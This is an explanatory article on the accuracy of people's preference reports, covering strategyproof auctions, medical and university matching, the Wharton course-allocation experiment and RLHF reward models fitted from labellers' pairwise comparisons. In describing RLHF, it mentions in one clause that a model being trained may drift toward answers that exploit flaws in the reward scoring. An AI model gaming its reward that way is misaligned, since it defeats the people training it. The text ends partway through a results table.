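# How accurately people report their preferences, and what their errors do to truthful mechanisms and reward models

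## What counts as an accurate preference report

A preference report is a person's statement of what they prefer, given to a mechanism or in a labelling task, such as a bid in an auction, a ranked list of schools, or a click on the better of two chatbot answers. Market designers, the economists who write the rules for auctions and matching systems, use these reports to decide who gets what. AI developers pay people (labellers, or annotators) to judge language models' answers, then train later models on the judgments. Neither group can observe the preference itself to check whether the report is accurate.

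Economic theory mostly assumes that people can report their preferences perfectly. Budish and Kessler (2016), in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, thought this assumption was unrealistic for a new system for allocating course places at the Wharton business school, where a student might face hundreds of millions of feasible schedules, far too many to rank. So they asked whether students could report their preferences accurately enough for the system to deliver its theoretical benefits. This is the sensible standard, and it makes accuracy depend on what the report is used for. A student who accidentally swaps her ninth and tenth choices loses nothing if she gets her first, but swapping her first and second can keep her out of the course she wanted most.

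### What a mechanism needs from a report

A truthful mechanism, which economists also call strategyproof, is a procedure in which no participant can gain by misreporting. Budish and Kessler explained this to their subjects by comparing it to instructing someone who shops on your behalf, since you get the wrong goods if you mislead the shopper. Such a mechanism removes the motive to lie, but it doesn't help a person who is willing to tell the truth and cannot express it in the form the mechanism requires.

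Market designers judge an allocation partly by its efficiency, which is the total value it gives participants according to their true preferences. Suppose the last seat on a course is worth 90 points to Ann and 40 to Ben, but Ann types 9 instead of 90, so the mechanism gives the seat to Ben. Anyone who computes efficiency from the reports will count this as a success, because Ben reported the higher value. By their true preferences, the allocation is worth 50 points less than if Ann had received the seat. An accurate evaluation therefore needs some evidence about preferences from outside the reports.

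Reports also differ in how much people must report. An ordinal report only ranks the options, while a cardinal report also gives the size of the differences between them. Budish and Kessler give two cases that show when this distinction matters. In both, a student has ranked ten courses and must compare two schedules of five, where a schedule is worth the sum of its courses. If one schedule holds her 1st, 3rd, 5th, 7th and 9th favourites and the other her 2nd, 4th, 6th, 8th and 10th, her ranking is enough to show that the first is better, because each of its courses beats its counterpart in the second. But if one holds her 1st, 2nd, 8th, 9th and 10th and the other her 3rd to 7th, she can't tell from the ranking alone which is better. The answer depends on how much more she values her top two courses than the rest, and she has to get those numbers right.

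### From comparisons to a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labellers give ordinal reports, and developers build a cardinal score from them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure, which starts with a language model that developers have already trained to imitate good answers written by people.

1. **Compare.** Labellers see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one (a pairwise comparison). People often find this much easier than writing an ideal answer themselves, which is a large part of the reason for asking in this way.
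2. **Fit a reward model.** Developers train a second model to give every answer a single number, so that the answers people picked tend to get higher numbers than the ones they passed over.
3. **Train against it.** The first model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the first model towards answers that score well. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying far from the starting point, since the model may otherwise drift towards answers that exploit flaws in the scoring.

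The second step needs an assumption that ties scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring answer A to answer B a logistic function of the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, so labellers should pick A in about 73 of 100 comparisons. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can determine only the differences between scores, so a single score has no meaning on its own.

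To fit the formula, the developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If labellers pick A three times out of four, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3. The size of that difference depends entirely on how often people pick the other answer. A split vote therefore counts as evidence that two answers are close in quality, whether the labellers found them nearly equal, clicked carelessly or belonged to two groups that want different things.

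In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions behind the procedure: the person has a preference about the answers, the task captures it, and pooling recovers the true signal when people disagree. Much of the technical literature focuses on the third, but the first two matter just as much for accuracy, and they can fail for quite different reasons.

### How a report goes wrong

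The simplest failure is a slip, or too little effort to avoid one. Budish and Kessler could not reward careful answers with real course places, and they calculated what would happen if some "non-triers" answered every comparison by tossing a coin. If one subject in ten did so and the rest never erred, 95% of the answers would still be right. Coin tosses produce random error, which favours neither option and shrinks when a researcher averages many answers. But low effort can also produce systematic error, which goes in the same direction across people or items and so survives averaging. For example, the form in the Wharton laboratory counted any course left blank as worth zero, so a student who stopped early undervalued every course she had not reached.

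Even a careful person can't report a preference accurately if the form has no way to express it. The Wharton form let students enter a value for each course, plus a bonus or penalty for any two courses together. They could not ask for at least one class on every day from Monday to Thursday, and asking for at most one of ten similar courses took 45 separate penalties, one for every pair. A labelling task with two buttons allows even less detail. A labeller who thinks both answers are bad, or who finds one more accurate and the other kinder, still has to choose one.

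Slips and ill-fitting forms both cause reporting errors, which are unintended gaps between report and preference. A strategic misreport is a deliberately false report made to get a better outcome. Wharton's old system encouraged strategic misreports because students bid artificial points for courses, and a good bid depended on what everyone else was going to bid. Under a truthful mechanism, misreporting cannot get a participant a better outcome, although those who do not believe this may still misreport. Labellers have less obvious stakes, but one who wanted a model to share his politics could mark down answers he knew were better.

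The last possibility is that the person has no settled preference for the report to match. Survey researchers use the term non-attitudes for the answers of people who hold no opinion but reply anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues take the idea from Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times correlated only weakly on several issues. Constructed preferences are a milder case, in which a person forms a judgment on the spot from whatever seems relevant, and a different wording may produce a different judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that labels for language models contain both. If a labeller has no view at all, it makes little sense to call the report inaccurate, and more training will not give them a view. A "don't know" button might help, since survey answers shift dramatically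 when researchers add that option.

### Stand-ins for the truth

Since nobody can observe the preference itself, every measurement of accuracy sets the report against something else.

Experimental economists usually assign preferences to their subjects. A subject learns that a certain bundle of goods is worth $25 to her, takes part in the mechanism, and receives $25 if she gets the bundle. Because the researcher knows the exact values, the experiment can test whether people act on the advice that honest reporting is in their interest. Budish and Kessler object that this leaves out the hard part, which is expressing preferences of one's own. The subject only has to copy the values if the researcher states them in the mechanism's format, and otherwise she converts them from one format to another, both of which the researcher invented.

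They instead let students report their preferences over real courses, then showed them up to 19 pairs of complete schedules and asked which of each pair they preferred. They treated the direct choice as the truth because a single concrete comparison is far simpler than putting numbers on a long list of courses. This assumption is reasonable but could be wrong. The students had no stake in their answers, and 19 pairs cover very few of the roughly 50,000 schedules possible in the laboratory.

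Budish and Kessler use pairwise choices as the yardstick for accuracy, but in RLHF the pairwise choice is the report whose accuracy is in doubt. A business student choosing between timetables of courses she knows about probably reports her preference more accurately than a labeller deciding which of two answers to a stranger is less harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many labelling tasks plausibly draw on stable preferences, particularly where one answer is clearly better. Evidence that direct choices work for timetables applies more readily to those tasks than to contested ones.

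One way to test the yardstick is to ask the same question twice. Budish and Kessler put the same pair of schedules at the start and end of the series, with left and right swapped, and 17 of the 115 students who faced the question answered inconsistently. They could not declare a tie, so some of the 17 may have liked both schedules equally. The count may also understate how many were undecided. A person who chooses at random both times gives the same answer twice in half of all cases, so if the 17 were choosing at random, about as many others probably did the same and happened to answer consistently.

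Other versions of the test change the wording, or ask about several items that depend on the same value. None of them will catch a person who makes the same error every time. Ghafouri and colleagues imagine three labellers, one who takes "helpful" to mean informative, another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third who takes it to mean actionable. Each could answer with perfect consistency, but a developer who pooled their answers would be averaging measurements of different things. To detect this, a researcher has to compare how groups of labellers use the criterion, or ask them what they understood by it.

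Agreement between people is easier to measure, since it needs only two labellers on the same item, but it is harder to interpret. Students who want different courses have not made a mistake, whereas people who disagree on a question of fact probably include someone who has. Much labelling falls between these cases, so low agreement may reflect carelessness or an honest difference in values. High agreement may only show that everyone has the same bias. Researchers have often not reported agreement at all. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methods sections gave no agreement statistics.

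Finally, some judgments depend partly on facts that a third party can look up. In an example Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models, someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma; another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that it is good to check the latest sources. The person preferred the second answer. A reference work can confirm the name, but not whether the person wanted the added advice. Experts can check more than reference works can, such as medical or legal advice, but what they judge correct can still differ from what the user prefers without anyone having made an error.

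### What people still compare

Human comparisons are no longer the only signal used to train language models. When a task has a checkable result, such as a maths problem or code that must pass tests, developers can reward the result directly. This works only if the task has a clear ground truth, and *RubricHub* (2026) cites that limit to explain the recent interest in rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria for a good answer. A language model typically judges the answer on each criterion, and training then depends heavily on the quality of that judge, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). People can have a very small role in such work. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three ordinary users made pairwise judgments alongside several AI judges, only as a sanity check.

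Laboratories still ask people for their preferences, though. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the document that accompanies a model's release, Anthropic lists "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" as the work it gets from crowd workers. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the text and image material for reinforcement learning but doesn't specify whether people or models supplied the preferences. The company may also train on chats about which users have sent feedback, for instance with the thumbs buttons. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it. Outsiders therefore can't easily establish how much any given model relies on human judgment.

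Ghafouri and colleagues see preference data as still central in safety training, personalisation and evaluation. If they are right, automatic checks have taken over many of the questions with definite answers, and people are left with more questions about what is acceptable or harmful. Those are the questions on which a labeller is least likely to have a settled preference to report.

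## Mistaken reports in auctions and matching systems that reward truth

The second-price auction is a truthful mechanism for selling one item. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to a bidder. If her strongest rival bids $80, any bid above that wins her the painting for $80, a gain of $20. If the rival bids $120, she can win only by paying $120, a loss of $20. Her bid determines whether she wins, but not what she pays. A bid of $100 wins whenever winning is profitable and loses whenever it isn't, so no other bid can do better.

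An erroneous bid hurts the bidder only if the best rival bid falls between her bid and her value. Suppose she values the item at $100. If she types $115 and the best rival bid is $110, she wins but pays $10 more than her value. If she types $85 and the best rival bid is $90, she misses a $10 gain. In both cases her loss is the difference between the rival bid and her value, so it cannot exceed the size of her error.

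*Approximate Strategyproofness* (Lubin and Parkes, 2012) lists the usual reasons for wanting this property. Participants needn't guess what others will do, organisers can give everyone the same advice, and researchers can reasonably treat the reports as true preferences. William Vickrey, the economist who analysed the auction in 1961, described the first benefit in terms of effort. In a passage quoted in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017), he wrote that a bidder can "confine his efforts and attention to an appraisal of the value" of the item to himself. The bidder may still get that appraisal wrong.

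### How much value errors can destroy

Suppose every bid is within some amount d of the bidder's true value. Call the winner W and the person who values the item most H, and write v for a true value and r for a report. W won, so her report was at least as high as H's. Her report exceeds her value by at most d, and H's falls short of his by at most d. Therefore:

v(W) ≥ r(W) − d ≥ r(H) − d ≥ v(H) − 2d

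The auction loses at most 2d of value, however many people bid. It loses that much only if the winner overstates by the full d and the person who values the item most understates by the full d.

The argument extends to a mechanism that divides many items among n participants by choosing the allocation with the highest total reported value. Let V(x) be the true total value of an allocation x and R(x) the reported total. If each participant's reported value for whatever she would receive is always within d of the truth, then V(x) and R(x) differ by at most nd. Let x* be the best allocation and y the one the mechanism chooses. Then:

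V(y) ≥ R(y) − nd ≥ R(x*) − nd ≥ V(x*) − 2nd

The loss is at most 2d per participant, or 2d × n in total for n participants, where d is the error in a participant's reported value for everything they receive together. A student who overvalues each of five courses by 10 points may overvalue the whole schedule by 50. The bound also requires a mechanism that maximises total reported value, which many matching systems do not do because they collect only rankings.

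Losses are usually well below the bound. Take two bidders with values of 100 and 90, whose errors are independent and uniform between −20 and 20. With d = 20 the bound is 40, but the actual loss can't exceed 10, the gap between the two values. The bidder with the lower value wins when her error exceeds the other bidder's by more than 10. The difference between the two errors has a triangular distribution from −40 to 40, so this happens with probability 30²/3200, or about 28%. The expected loss is 10 × 0.28, or about 2.8.

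The expected loss isn't much larger for other gaps. For a gap of g up to 40, it is g(40 − g)²/3200, which peaks at about 3 when g is a little over 13. The wrong bidder seldom wins when the gap is wide, and little value is lost if she wins when it is narrow.

Errors can also harm bidders without reducing efficiency. If both bidders overbid by 20, the one who values the item more still wins, but she pays 110 for something worth 100 to her. A systematic error that every bidder shares doesn't change the order of the bids, so it can cost the winner money without affecting who wins.

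### Sealed bids and rising prices

Li measured such errors in an experiment with 144 students at Ohio State University. He told each student what a prize was worth to them in money, so nobody had to work out a preference. The students played in groups of four. Half of the groups played ten rounds of a sealed-bid second-price auction. The other half played an ascending clock auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder remains, and that bidder pays the price on the clock. Choosing when to quit is equivalent to choosing a bid, so standard theory predicts the same result in both auctions.

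Bidders made much larger errors with sealed bids than with the clock. Li measured the gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which are equal if everyone follows the best strategy. In the first five rounds, the average gap was $8.04 with sealed bids and $3.19 with the clock. In the last five, it was $4.99 and $1.77. The winner could expect a profit of about $4 if everyone bid truthfully, so even after practice, the average error with sealed bids was larger than the expected profit.

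Li attributes the difference to how easily people can see that telling the truth is best. He calls a mechanism obviously strategyproof if, at the first point where a participant could depart from the truthful strategy, the best outcome she could get by departing is no better than the worst she could get by sticking to it.

The clock auction passes this test. Suppose the prize is worth $10 to a bidder and the clock shows $8. If she quits, she gets nothing. If she plans to stay until $10, the worst outcome is that she also gets nothing. Once the price is above $10, quitting still gets her nothing, while staying gets her nothing at best and could lose her money.

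The sealed-bid second-price auction is strategyproof, but truthful bidding in it is not obviously dominant. Suppose a bidder values the prize at $10. A bid of $11 might win it for $6, while a bid of $10 might win nothing. To see that $10 is still the better bid, she has to consider the possible rival bids one at a time and notice that the extra dollar matters only when it makes her overpay. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when someone who can't reason case by case like this could still recognise it as the best one.

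Li found the same pattern in a simpler game, in which four players shared out four cash prizes in order of priority. The allocation was wrong in 7% of games when players took turns to pick a prize, and in 36% when they submitted ranked lists in advance and a computer picked for them. The most common mistake in the lists was to put the second-largest sum first. Low stakes don't seem to explain the errors, since the figures were 8% and 40% when he later ran a single round with 404 new subjects and prizes twelve times as large.

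Li did not tell subjects in the instructions that reporting truthfully was the best strategy, so his error rates may be higher than in markets where organisers give that advice. Presentation may also explain some of the differences between auction formats. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch report in *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions* that what bidders learn from feedback depends largely on how the auction presents it, not only on the information it contains.

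### Ranking hospitals and graduate programmes

Medical graduates in the United States get their first hospital posts through a central match that uses a version of deferred acceptance. Applicants and programmes rank each other, and a computer sends each applicant to her first choice. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants move to their next choice, where they can displace someone provisionally kept. The process stops when no rejected applicant has a choice left to try.

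Under deferred acceptance, applicants lose nothing by ranking a competitive choice first. Someone whose first choice rejects her competes for her second on the same terms as if she had listed it first. The Boston mechanism, an older way of assigning school places, instead makes each round's acceptances final. An applicant rejected by her first choice may find her second already full, so she may do better by listing a safe option first. An applicant who does the same under deferred acceptance can only hurt herself.

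Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, tested 1,714 medical students days after they submitted their lists to the real match. The students ranked five hypothetical programmes, which offered gift cards worth $50, $25, $15, $10 and $7.50 to anyone who matched there. The researchers told them that the usual algorithm would apply and linked to the official training materials. The best list ranked the programmes from the highest amount to the lowest, but 23.3% submitted something else. Most of these students put the programmes in the wrong order, and most of the others left some out.

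Those who misreported earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for the rest. The gap overstates what their mistakes cost, because the researchers randomly gave each student a test score that affected their chances of admission, and students with low scores were more likely to misreport.

The students had little money at stake, but Rees-Jones and Skowronek have some evidence that the result carries over to real applications. Among students who admitted to misreporting in the real match, 33.0% also misreported in the experiment, compared with 22.6% of the others.

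Stronger evidence comes from Israel, where applicants for graduate study in psychology have used deferred acceptance since 2014. Some programmes offer the same place with or without a scholarship, and applicants rank the two versions separately. In *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, later published as *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures* (2021), Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer looked for applicants who ranked the unfunded version above the funded one, or listed only the unfunded one. Such a report is dominated, meaning it can never get the applicant a better result than the truthful list and sometimes gets her a worse one. Of the 672 lists where the researchers could have detected this mistake, 130 (19.3%) contained it.

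It is hard to believe that some applicants really preferred not to have the money, since the scholarships carried prestige and no obligations, and programmes never saw the lists. Among the 289 applicants who ranked several programmes of this kind, 24 put the funded place higher in one programme but not in another, so a consistent dislike of scholarships can't explain their rankings.

The organisers told applicants in every email to submit their true preferences, and a warning popped up if a list included only one version of a place. Yet in a survey after the first match, 18% of respondents thought there was an advantage in ranking programmes where they had a better chance, even though the question stated that there was none.

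### Misunderstanding the rules and not knowing what one wants

In all of these studies the right order is obvious, because more money is better than less. The studies are therefore good evidence that people misunderstand or distrust the incentives, but they don't show how well people know their own preferences.

The two problems can produce the same bad list. Suppose an applicant ranks a suburban hospital above a city one. She may prefer the city hospital but misreport strategically because she thinks it wouldn't take her, which gains her nothing. Or she may have tried to report honestly and misjudged how much she would dislike the commute. The efficiency bound depends only on the size of the error, but explaining the rules can help only in the first case.

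Surveys suggest that the first case is common. *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Rees-Jones, 2016) surveyed participants in the American residency match. According to a summary by Hassidim and colleagues, 17% of the 579 respondents said their list was not their true order of preference, and 5% gave strategic reasons. The rest of the 17% cited other reasons, such as family or location, or had made a mistake. The 17% is hard to interpret, because someone who counts her family's wishes as separate from her "true" preferences may have submitted exactly the right list. In Israel, on the other hand, only 29 of the 53 respondents who had submitted a dominated list admitted to it. People seem to overstate their own misreporting in some cases and understate it in others.

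Some misreports may not be mistakes. Meisner (2021), in *Report-dependent utility and strategy-proofness*, assumes that people dislike rejection and enjoy getting what they said they wanted most. Such a person might leave out an unlikely first choice to avoid disappointment, which would be sensible given her preferences. Rees-Jones and Skowronek looked for a related motive by asking half of their students, just before they submitted their lists, where they expected to match. This made no significant difference to how many reported truthfully. The test is indirect, but with five gift cards at stake, confusion seems a more likely explanation than fear of disappointment.

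If confusion is the main cause, better explanations should help, but the evidence is mixed. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, tested different descriptions of the mechanism and found small average effects on behaviour. However, participants whose understanding of strategyproofness passed a certain threshold reported truthfully at very high rates. Some of them might have worked out the best strategy from any description. In the experiment with medical students, too, those who did better on a reasoning test were more likely to submit the right list.

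The source of advice may also matter. Medical students who had taken advice from the official match website were 12 percentage points more likely to report truthfully in the experiment. Advice from other students was not associated with truthfulness after controlling for other factors, and much of the advice that students described was wrong. These are correlations, so it may just be that careful students were more likely to read the website. In the Israeli match, about a fifth of the relevant lists contained an obvious mistake despite repeated official advice.

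A designer can sometimes avoid the need for explanation by choosing an obviously strategyproof mechanism. But Rees-Jones and Skowronek cite a proof that no such mechanism can guarantee a stable match, in which no applicant and programme would both prefer each other to what they got. Even in a clock auction, bidders need to know roughly what the item is worth to them. Someone who overestimates its value by $20 will stay in until the price is $20 too high. That kind of error is the main worry for preferences over whole course schedules, which the Wharton experiment examined.

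### Mistakes that change nothing

A dominated report can be harmless. An applicant who leaves out a scholarship she had no chance of winning gets the same result as she would have with a truthful list. *Strategic 'Mistakes'* (Artemov, Che and He, 2017) examines how often this happens in university admissions in the Australian state of Victoria.

Many courses there came in two versions that differed only in price. In 2007 the full fee was about 17,000 Australian dollars a year, and the median subsidised fee was about 7,000. Of 2,915 applicants who listed a full-fee course that also had a subsidised version, and who had room left on their lists, 1,009 omitted the cheaper version. The researchers added the missing course to each of these applicants' lists in turn, kept all other lists the same, and checked whether that applicant's assignment changed. It changed for between 14 and 201 of the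 1,009 (1.4% to 19.9%). The range is wide because nobody knows where the applicants would have ranked the missing course. The low figure comes from placing it just above the expensive version, and the high figure from placing it at the top of the list.

Victoria assigned places largely by exam score. Applicants with lower scores had less chance of admission to the cheap version and were more likely to omit it. Mistakes that changed the outcome were more common among applicants with high scores, who could get into more places and so had more to lose.

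*Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents* (2023), by the same three economists, compares this with the Israeli data, where correcting the 130 dominated lists one at a time would have changed the assignment of between 3 and 10 applicants. The paper also offers a theory of why such mistakes may do little damage in large markets. Suppose that programmes rank applicants by scores the applicants already know, and that applicants make only mistakes whose expected loss shrinks towards zero as the market grows. Then the final assignment comes arbitrarily close to the one that truthful lists would produce, even if almost everyone submits an untruthful list.

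These assumptions fit some real markets better than others. An applicant who knows her exam score and last year's cutoffs can tell fairly well which courses are out of reach. If admission depends on a lottery held after she applies, as in some school systems, she can't rule out any school this way, and the theory doesn't apply to her. In the experiment with medical students, every student had some chance at every programme, so any departure from the truthful list lowered expected earnings.

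The counts also include only mistakes that researchers can identify. In the 2015 Israeli survey, 59 of 292 respondents reported moving some programme up or down their list, but only 18 of them had submitted a detectably dominated list. Nobody knows how many of the other 41 missed out on a place because of the change.

Losses from mistaken reports can be rare but large for the people who bear them. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023), in *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, found that 11% of college applicants in Hungary passed up a free chance of a tuition waiver. Between 12.3% and 18.7% of these choices caused a loss, which averaged $6,600. These figures imply that roughly one applicant in 50 to 75 suffered such a loss. The average across all applicants is about $90 to $140, which an administrator might tolerate even though the few affected students lost far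 more.

Their results also suggest that people make these mistakes more often when the expected loss is smaller, which supports the assumption in Artemov and colleagues' theory. *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism* (2024) found that applicants passed up waivers more often when it became harder to get in with one. Passing up a waiver also isn't necessarily inefficient, since someone else may get it. Rees-Jones and Skowronek note that in Hungary relatively affluent applicants were more likely to forgo the scholarships, so more of the aid went to students who needed it.

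Reports that work well enough for assigning places can still mislead anyone who uses them to learn what people want. If able but pessimistic students leave a famous university off their lists, a researcher who takes the lists literally will conclude that they don't like it. Artemov and colleagues simulated a change in admissions policy. When they assumed that applicants would submit the same lists as before, they predicted 40% of the assignments wrongly. When they instead estimated preferences by assuming that each applicant had got her favourite of the places within her reach, and drew no conclusions about places beyond it, they predicted 4.5% wrongly.

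## The Wharton experiment on course schedules

A medical student who ranks a $15 gift card above a $50 one has clearly made a mistake, but an observer can't tell from a business student's five courses whether she would have preferred a different five. While Wharton was considering a replacement for its course auction, Budish and Kessler designed an experiment to detect errors in how students reported their preferences over course schedules.

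In late 2011, 132 MBA students took part in eight sessions in a computer laboratory. The 14 to 19 students in each session competed for places on 25 real Wharton courses, each with three to five seats. A Wharton committee chose the courses, favouring popular ones. Each student imagined that this was her last term and built two schedules of five courses, one in a shortened version of the existing auction and the other under the proposed replacement, approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes (A-CEEI). Half of the sessions began with the auction, and the order made no significant difference to the results.

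### The old auction

In Wharton's bidding-points auction, students bid for courses with artificial money. Each student in the laboratory had 5,000 points to divide among courses. If a course had four seats, the four highest bidders won them and each paid the fifth-highest bid. In three more rounds, students could buy and sell seats. The real auction ran for nine rounds, but the first round mostly decided who got the popular courses.

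This looks like a second-price auction, where truthful bidding is best, but the points are worthless outside the auction. A collector who bids $10,000 for a painting and loses can spend the money on something else, while a student who loses a course may graduate with unspent points. According to *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (2022), such auctions go wrong because they rest on the implicit assumption that students value leftover points.

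Students therefore have to guess what others will bid. First-round bids can't total more than 5,000 points, so a student who bids 2,000 on a course that sells for 300 could have bid the other 1,700 on other courses. If she expects a low price and bids only 400, she may lose her favourite course by a few points.

### How A-CEEI turns reports into schedules

Budish (2011), in *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*, proposed A-CEEI for settings like this, where people need bundles of things and can't pay real money. It has four steps:

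1. Each student reports her preferences.
2. The computer gives every student nearly the same budget, which in the experiment was 5,000 points plus a small random amount.
3. The computer searches for a price for each course, such that the popular courses are just full when every student gets the best schedule she can afford.
4. Each student receives that schedule.

The budgets have to differ slightly. Suppose two students both want the last seat in a course more than anything else. If their budgets are identical, no price lets only one of them afford it. If one has 5,000 points and the other 5,001, a price of 5,001 gives the seat to the second student.

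Even then, prices that fill every popular course exactly may not exist. Over the eight sessions, the computer left a total of ten seats empty in courses with a positive price and overfilled others by a total of two students.

The near-equal budgets also limit envy, which in this literature means preferring someone else's schedule to your own. A student could have afforded any schedule bought by someone with a smaller budget, so she can envy only people with slightly larger budgets. Budish, Cachon and colleagues (2017) explain in *Course Match* that removing a single course from the envied schedule is always enough to end the envy.

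Students have little reason to lie under A-CEEI. At any given prices, the computer buys the best affordable schedule according to the report, so a false report can only make it buy the wrong one. In a small market, a student might gain by shifting the prices, but this is hard to do. If she pretends not to want a course, its price may fall, but the computer won't buy it for her. Budish and Kessler therefore told their subjects to report truthfully and didn't mention that A-CEEI is only approximately strategyproof.

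Students can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences. Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, developed a much faster version of the mechanism and had a computer search for such lies in data from three schools. It found few or none at two schools, but at the third it found a simple one that the researchers had failed to predict in more than a year of work. They then added a rule that made successful lies much harder to find. Students in the laboratory had ten minutes and an unfamiliar form, so they were unlikely to discover such a trick, and their errors were probably unintended.

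### What students had to report

Students had ten minutes to fill in the form. They gave their favourite course a value of 100 and any other course they wanted a value from 1 to 100. The computer valued each schedule by adding up the values of its courses and any adjustments (bonuses or penalties for pairs of courses). Students could press a button to see their ten best schedules according to their report, and change their numbers if the list looked wrong.

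The median student gave a positive value to 12 of the 25 courses, the minimum the instructions recommended. At least half of the students made no adjustments.

Students enter cardinal values on the form, but A-CEEI uses them only to rank schedules. Small errors in the numbers can still change the ranking. Suppose course A costs 4,500 points, B and C cost 2,400 each, and several other courses are free. A student values A at 100, B at 70, C at 60 and each of the free courses at 20. With 5,000 points she can have A and four free courses, worth 180, or B, C and three free courses, worth 190. The computer buys the second schedule. If she had typed 45 for C instead of 60, her ranking of the individual courses would be the same, but the second schedule would be worth 175 and the computer would buy the first.

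### How often the reports were right

After using both mechanisms, students chose one schedule from each of up to 19 pairs and said whether each preference was slight, ordinary or strong. Budish and Kessler call this the elicited-preferences method. They counted a report as consistent with a choice if it gave the higher total to the schedule the student picked, and as a contradiction otherwise.

The first and last questions both compared the student's A-CEEI schedule with her auction schedule. Up to 12 more compared one of her schedules with a schedule that someone else in the session had received from the same mechanism. The rest compared her A-CEEI schedule with the ones she would have received if her budget had been 10% or 30% larger or smaller.

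The reports were consistent with 84.41% of the 1,661 choices, and with 92.11% of the 735 choices in which the student strongly preferred one schedule. Judging from the published percentages, about a third of the choices contradicted the student's report when she preferred one schedule only slightly. This pattern is reassuring, because a mistake between two nearly equal schedules does the student little harm.

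The contradictions were also mostly small. In half of them, the rejected schedule's reported value was higher by 38 points or less, about a tenth of the value of a typical A-CEEI schedule. Gaps of more than 100 points, the value of a favourite course, appeared in only 2.41% of all comparisons.

Even so, 75.4% of the students contradicted their reports at least once. Budish and Kessler contrast this with the 23.3% of medical students who misreported in the gift-card experiment, and suggest that Wharton's more demanding form may explain the difference. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the medical students each submitted one list of five items, while the Wharton students answered about 13 comparisons on average and were counted if they contradicted their reports even once. If each answer had an independent 15.59% chance of contradicting the report, about 89% of students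 would have had at least one contradiction. The actual figure was lower, so the errors were probably somewhat concentrated among particular students.

The 84% also depends on which pairs the students saw. Based on a student's own report, the schedules taken from other students had to be worth at least half as much as her A-CEEI schedule. A random pair would often include a schedule she didn't want, and most reports would rank such a pair correctly. The experiment measured accuracy on harder choices, which are also the most likely to affect what a student gets.

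### Where the errors came from

Students had the most trouble reporting cardinal values. Budish and Kessler set aside the comparisons that involved an adjustment and divided the remaining 1,574 into two groups. In most of them, the student's ranking of individual courses was enough to determine which schedule had the higher value under her report. In the other 369, the answer depended on the size of the numbers she had reported, as in the example of courses A, B and C. Contradictions were 21 percentage points more likely in this group. Given the average rate of 15.8%, that implies contradictions in about 32% of the comparisons that needed cardinal information and 11% of those that didn't.

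Part of the gap may arise because the schedules in the cardinal comparisons were closer in value. The choice is usually easy when a student prefers every course in one schedule to its counterpart in the other. But the gap was still 15 points after the researchers controlled for the difference between the two schedules' reported values, and about 18 points after they controlled for how strongly the student felt. Students seem to have known which courses they preferred much more reliably than how much they preferred them.

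The other causes look smaller, or the evidence for them is weaker:

- **Preferences the form couldn't express.** The committee thought that some students wanted at least one class on each day from Monday to Thursday, or no long gaps between classes. Contradictions were 6 percentage points more likely when the schedule with the lower reported value had one of these features and the other schedule lacked it. This result was only marginally significant, and at most 50 of the roughly 259 contradictions fitted the description. Students may have had other preferences that they couldn't express and nobody thought to test.
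- **Adjustments.** Comparisons that involved an adjustment had slightly fewer contradictions, but there were only 87 of them and the difference wasn't significant. The students who used adjustments may also have been the more careful ones.
- **Ability or effort.** Students with above-median grades had contradictions about 4 percentage points less often, which was again marginally significant.

Some later versions of the form don't ask for numbers. Budish and colleagues mention in their 2023 paper that students may rate courses as "favorite, great, good, fair", and a hand-tuned formula then converts these ratings into values. This spares students the task they found hardest, but whoever tunes the formula still has to decide how many good courses are worth one favourite. If the formula is wrong for a particular student, she can't correct it by reporting more carefully.

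### Did students get better schedules?

The committee needed to know whether A-CEEI gave students better schedules than the auction did, despite these errors. Budish and Kessler answered this both by using the students' direct choices and by treating the preferences they reported as accurate.

| | Direct choices | Reports taken as true |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred A-CEEI schedule | 56 | 79 |
| Preferred auction schedule | 42 | 35 |
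| No clear preference | 17 | 1 |
| Same schedule from both | 17 | 17 |
| Less envy under A-CEEI | 40 | 35 |
| Less envy under the auction | 23 | 4 |
| No envy under either | 65 | 93 |
| Equal envy under both | 4 | 0 |

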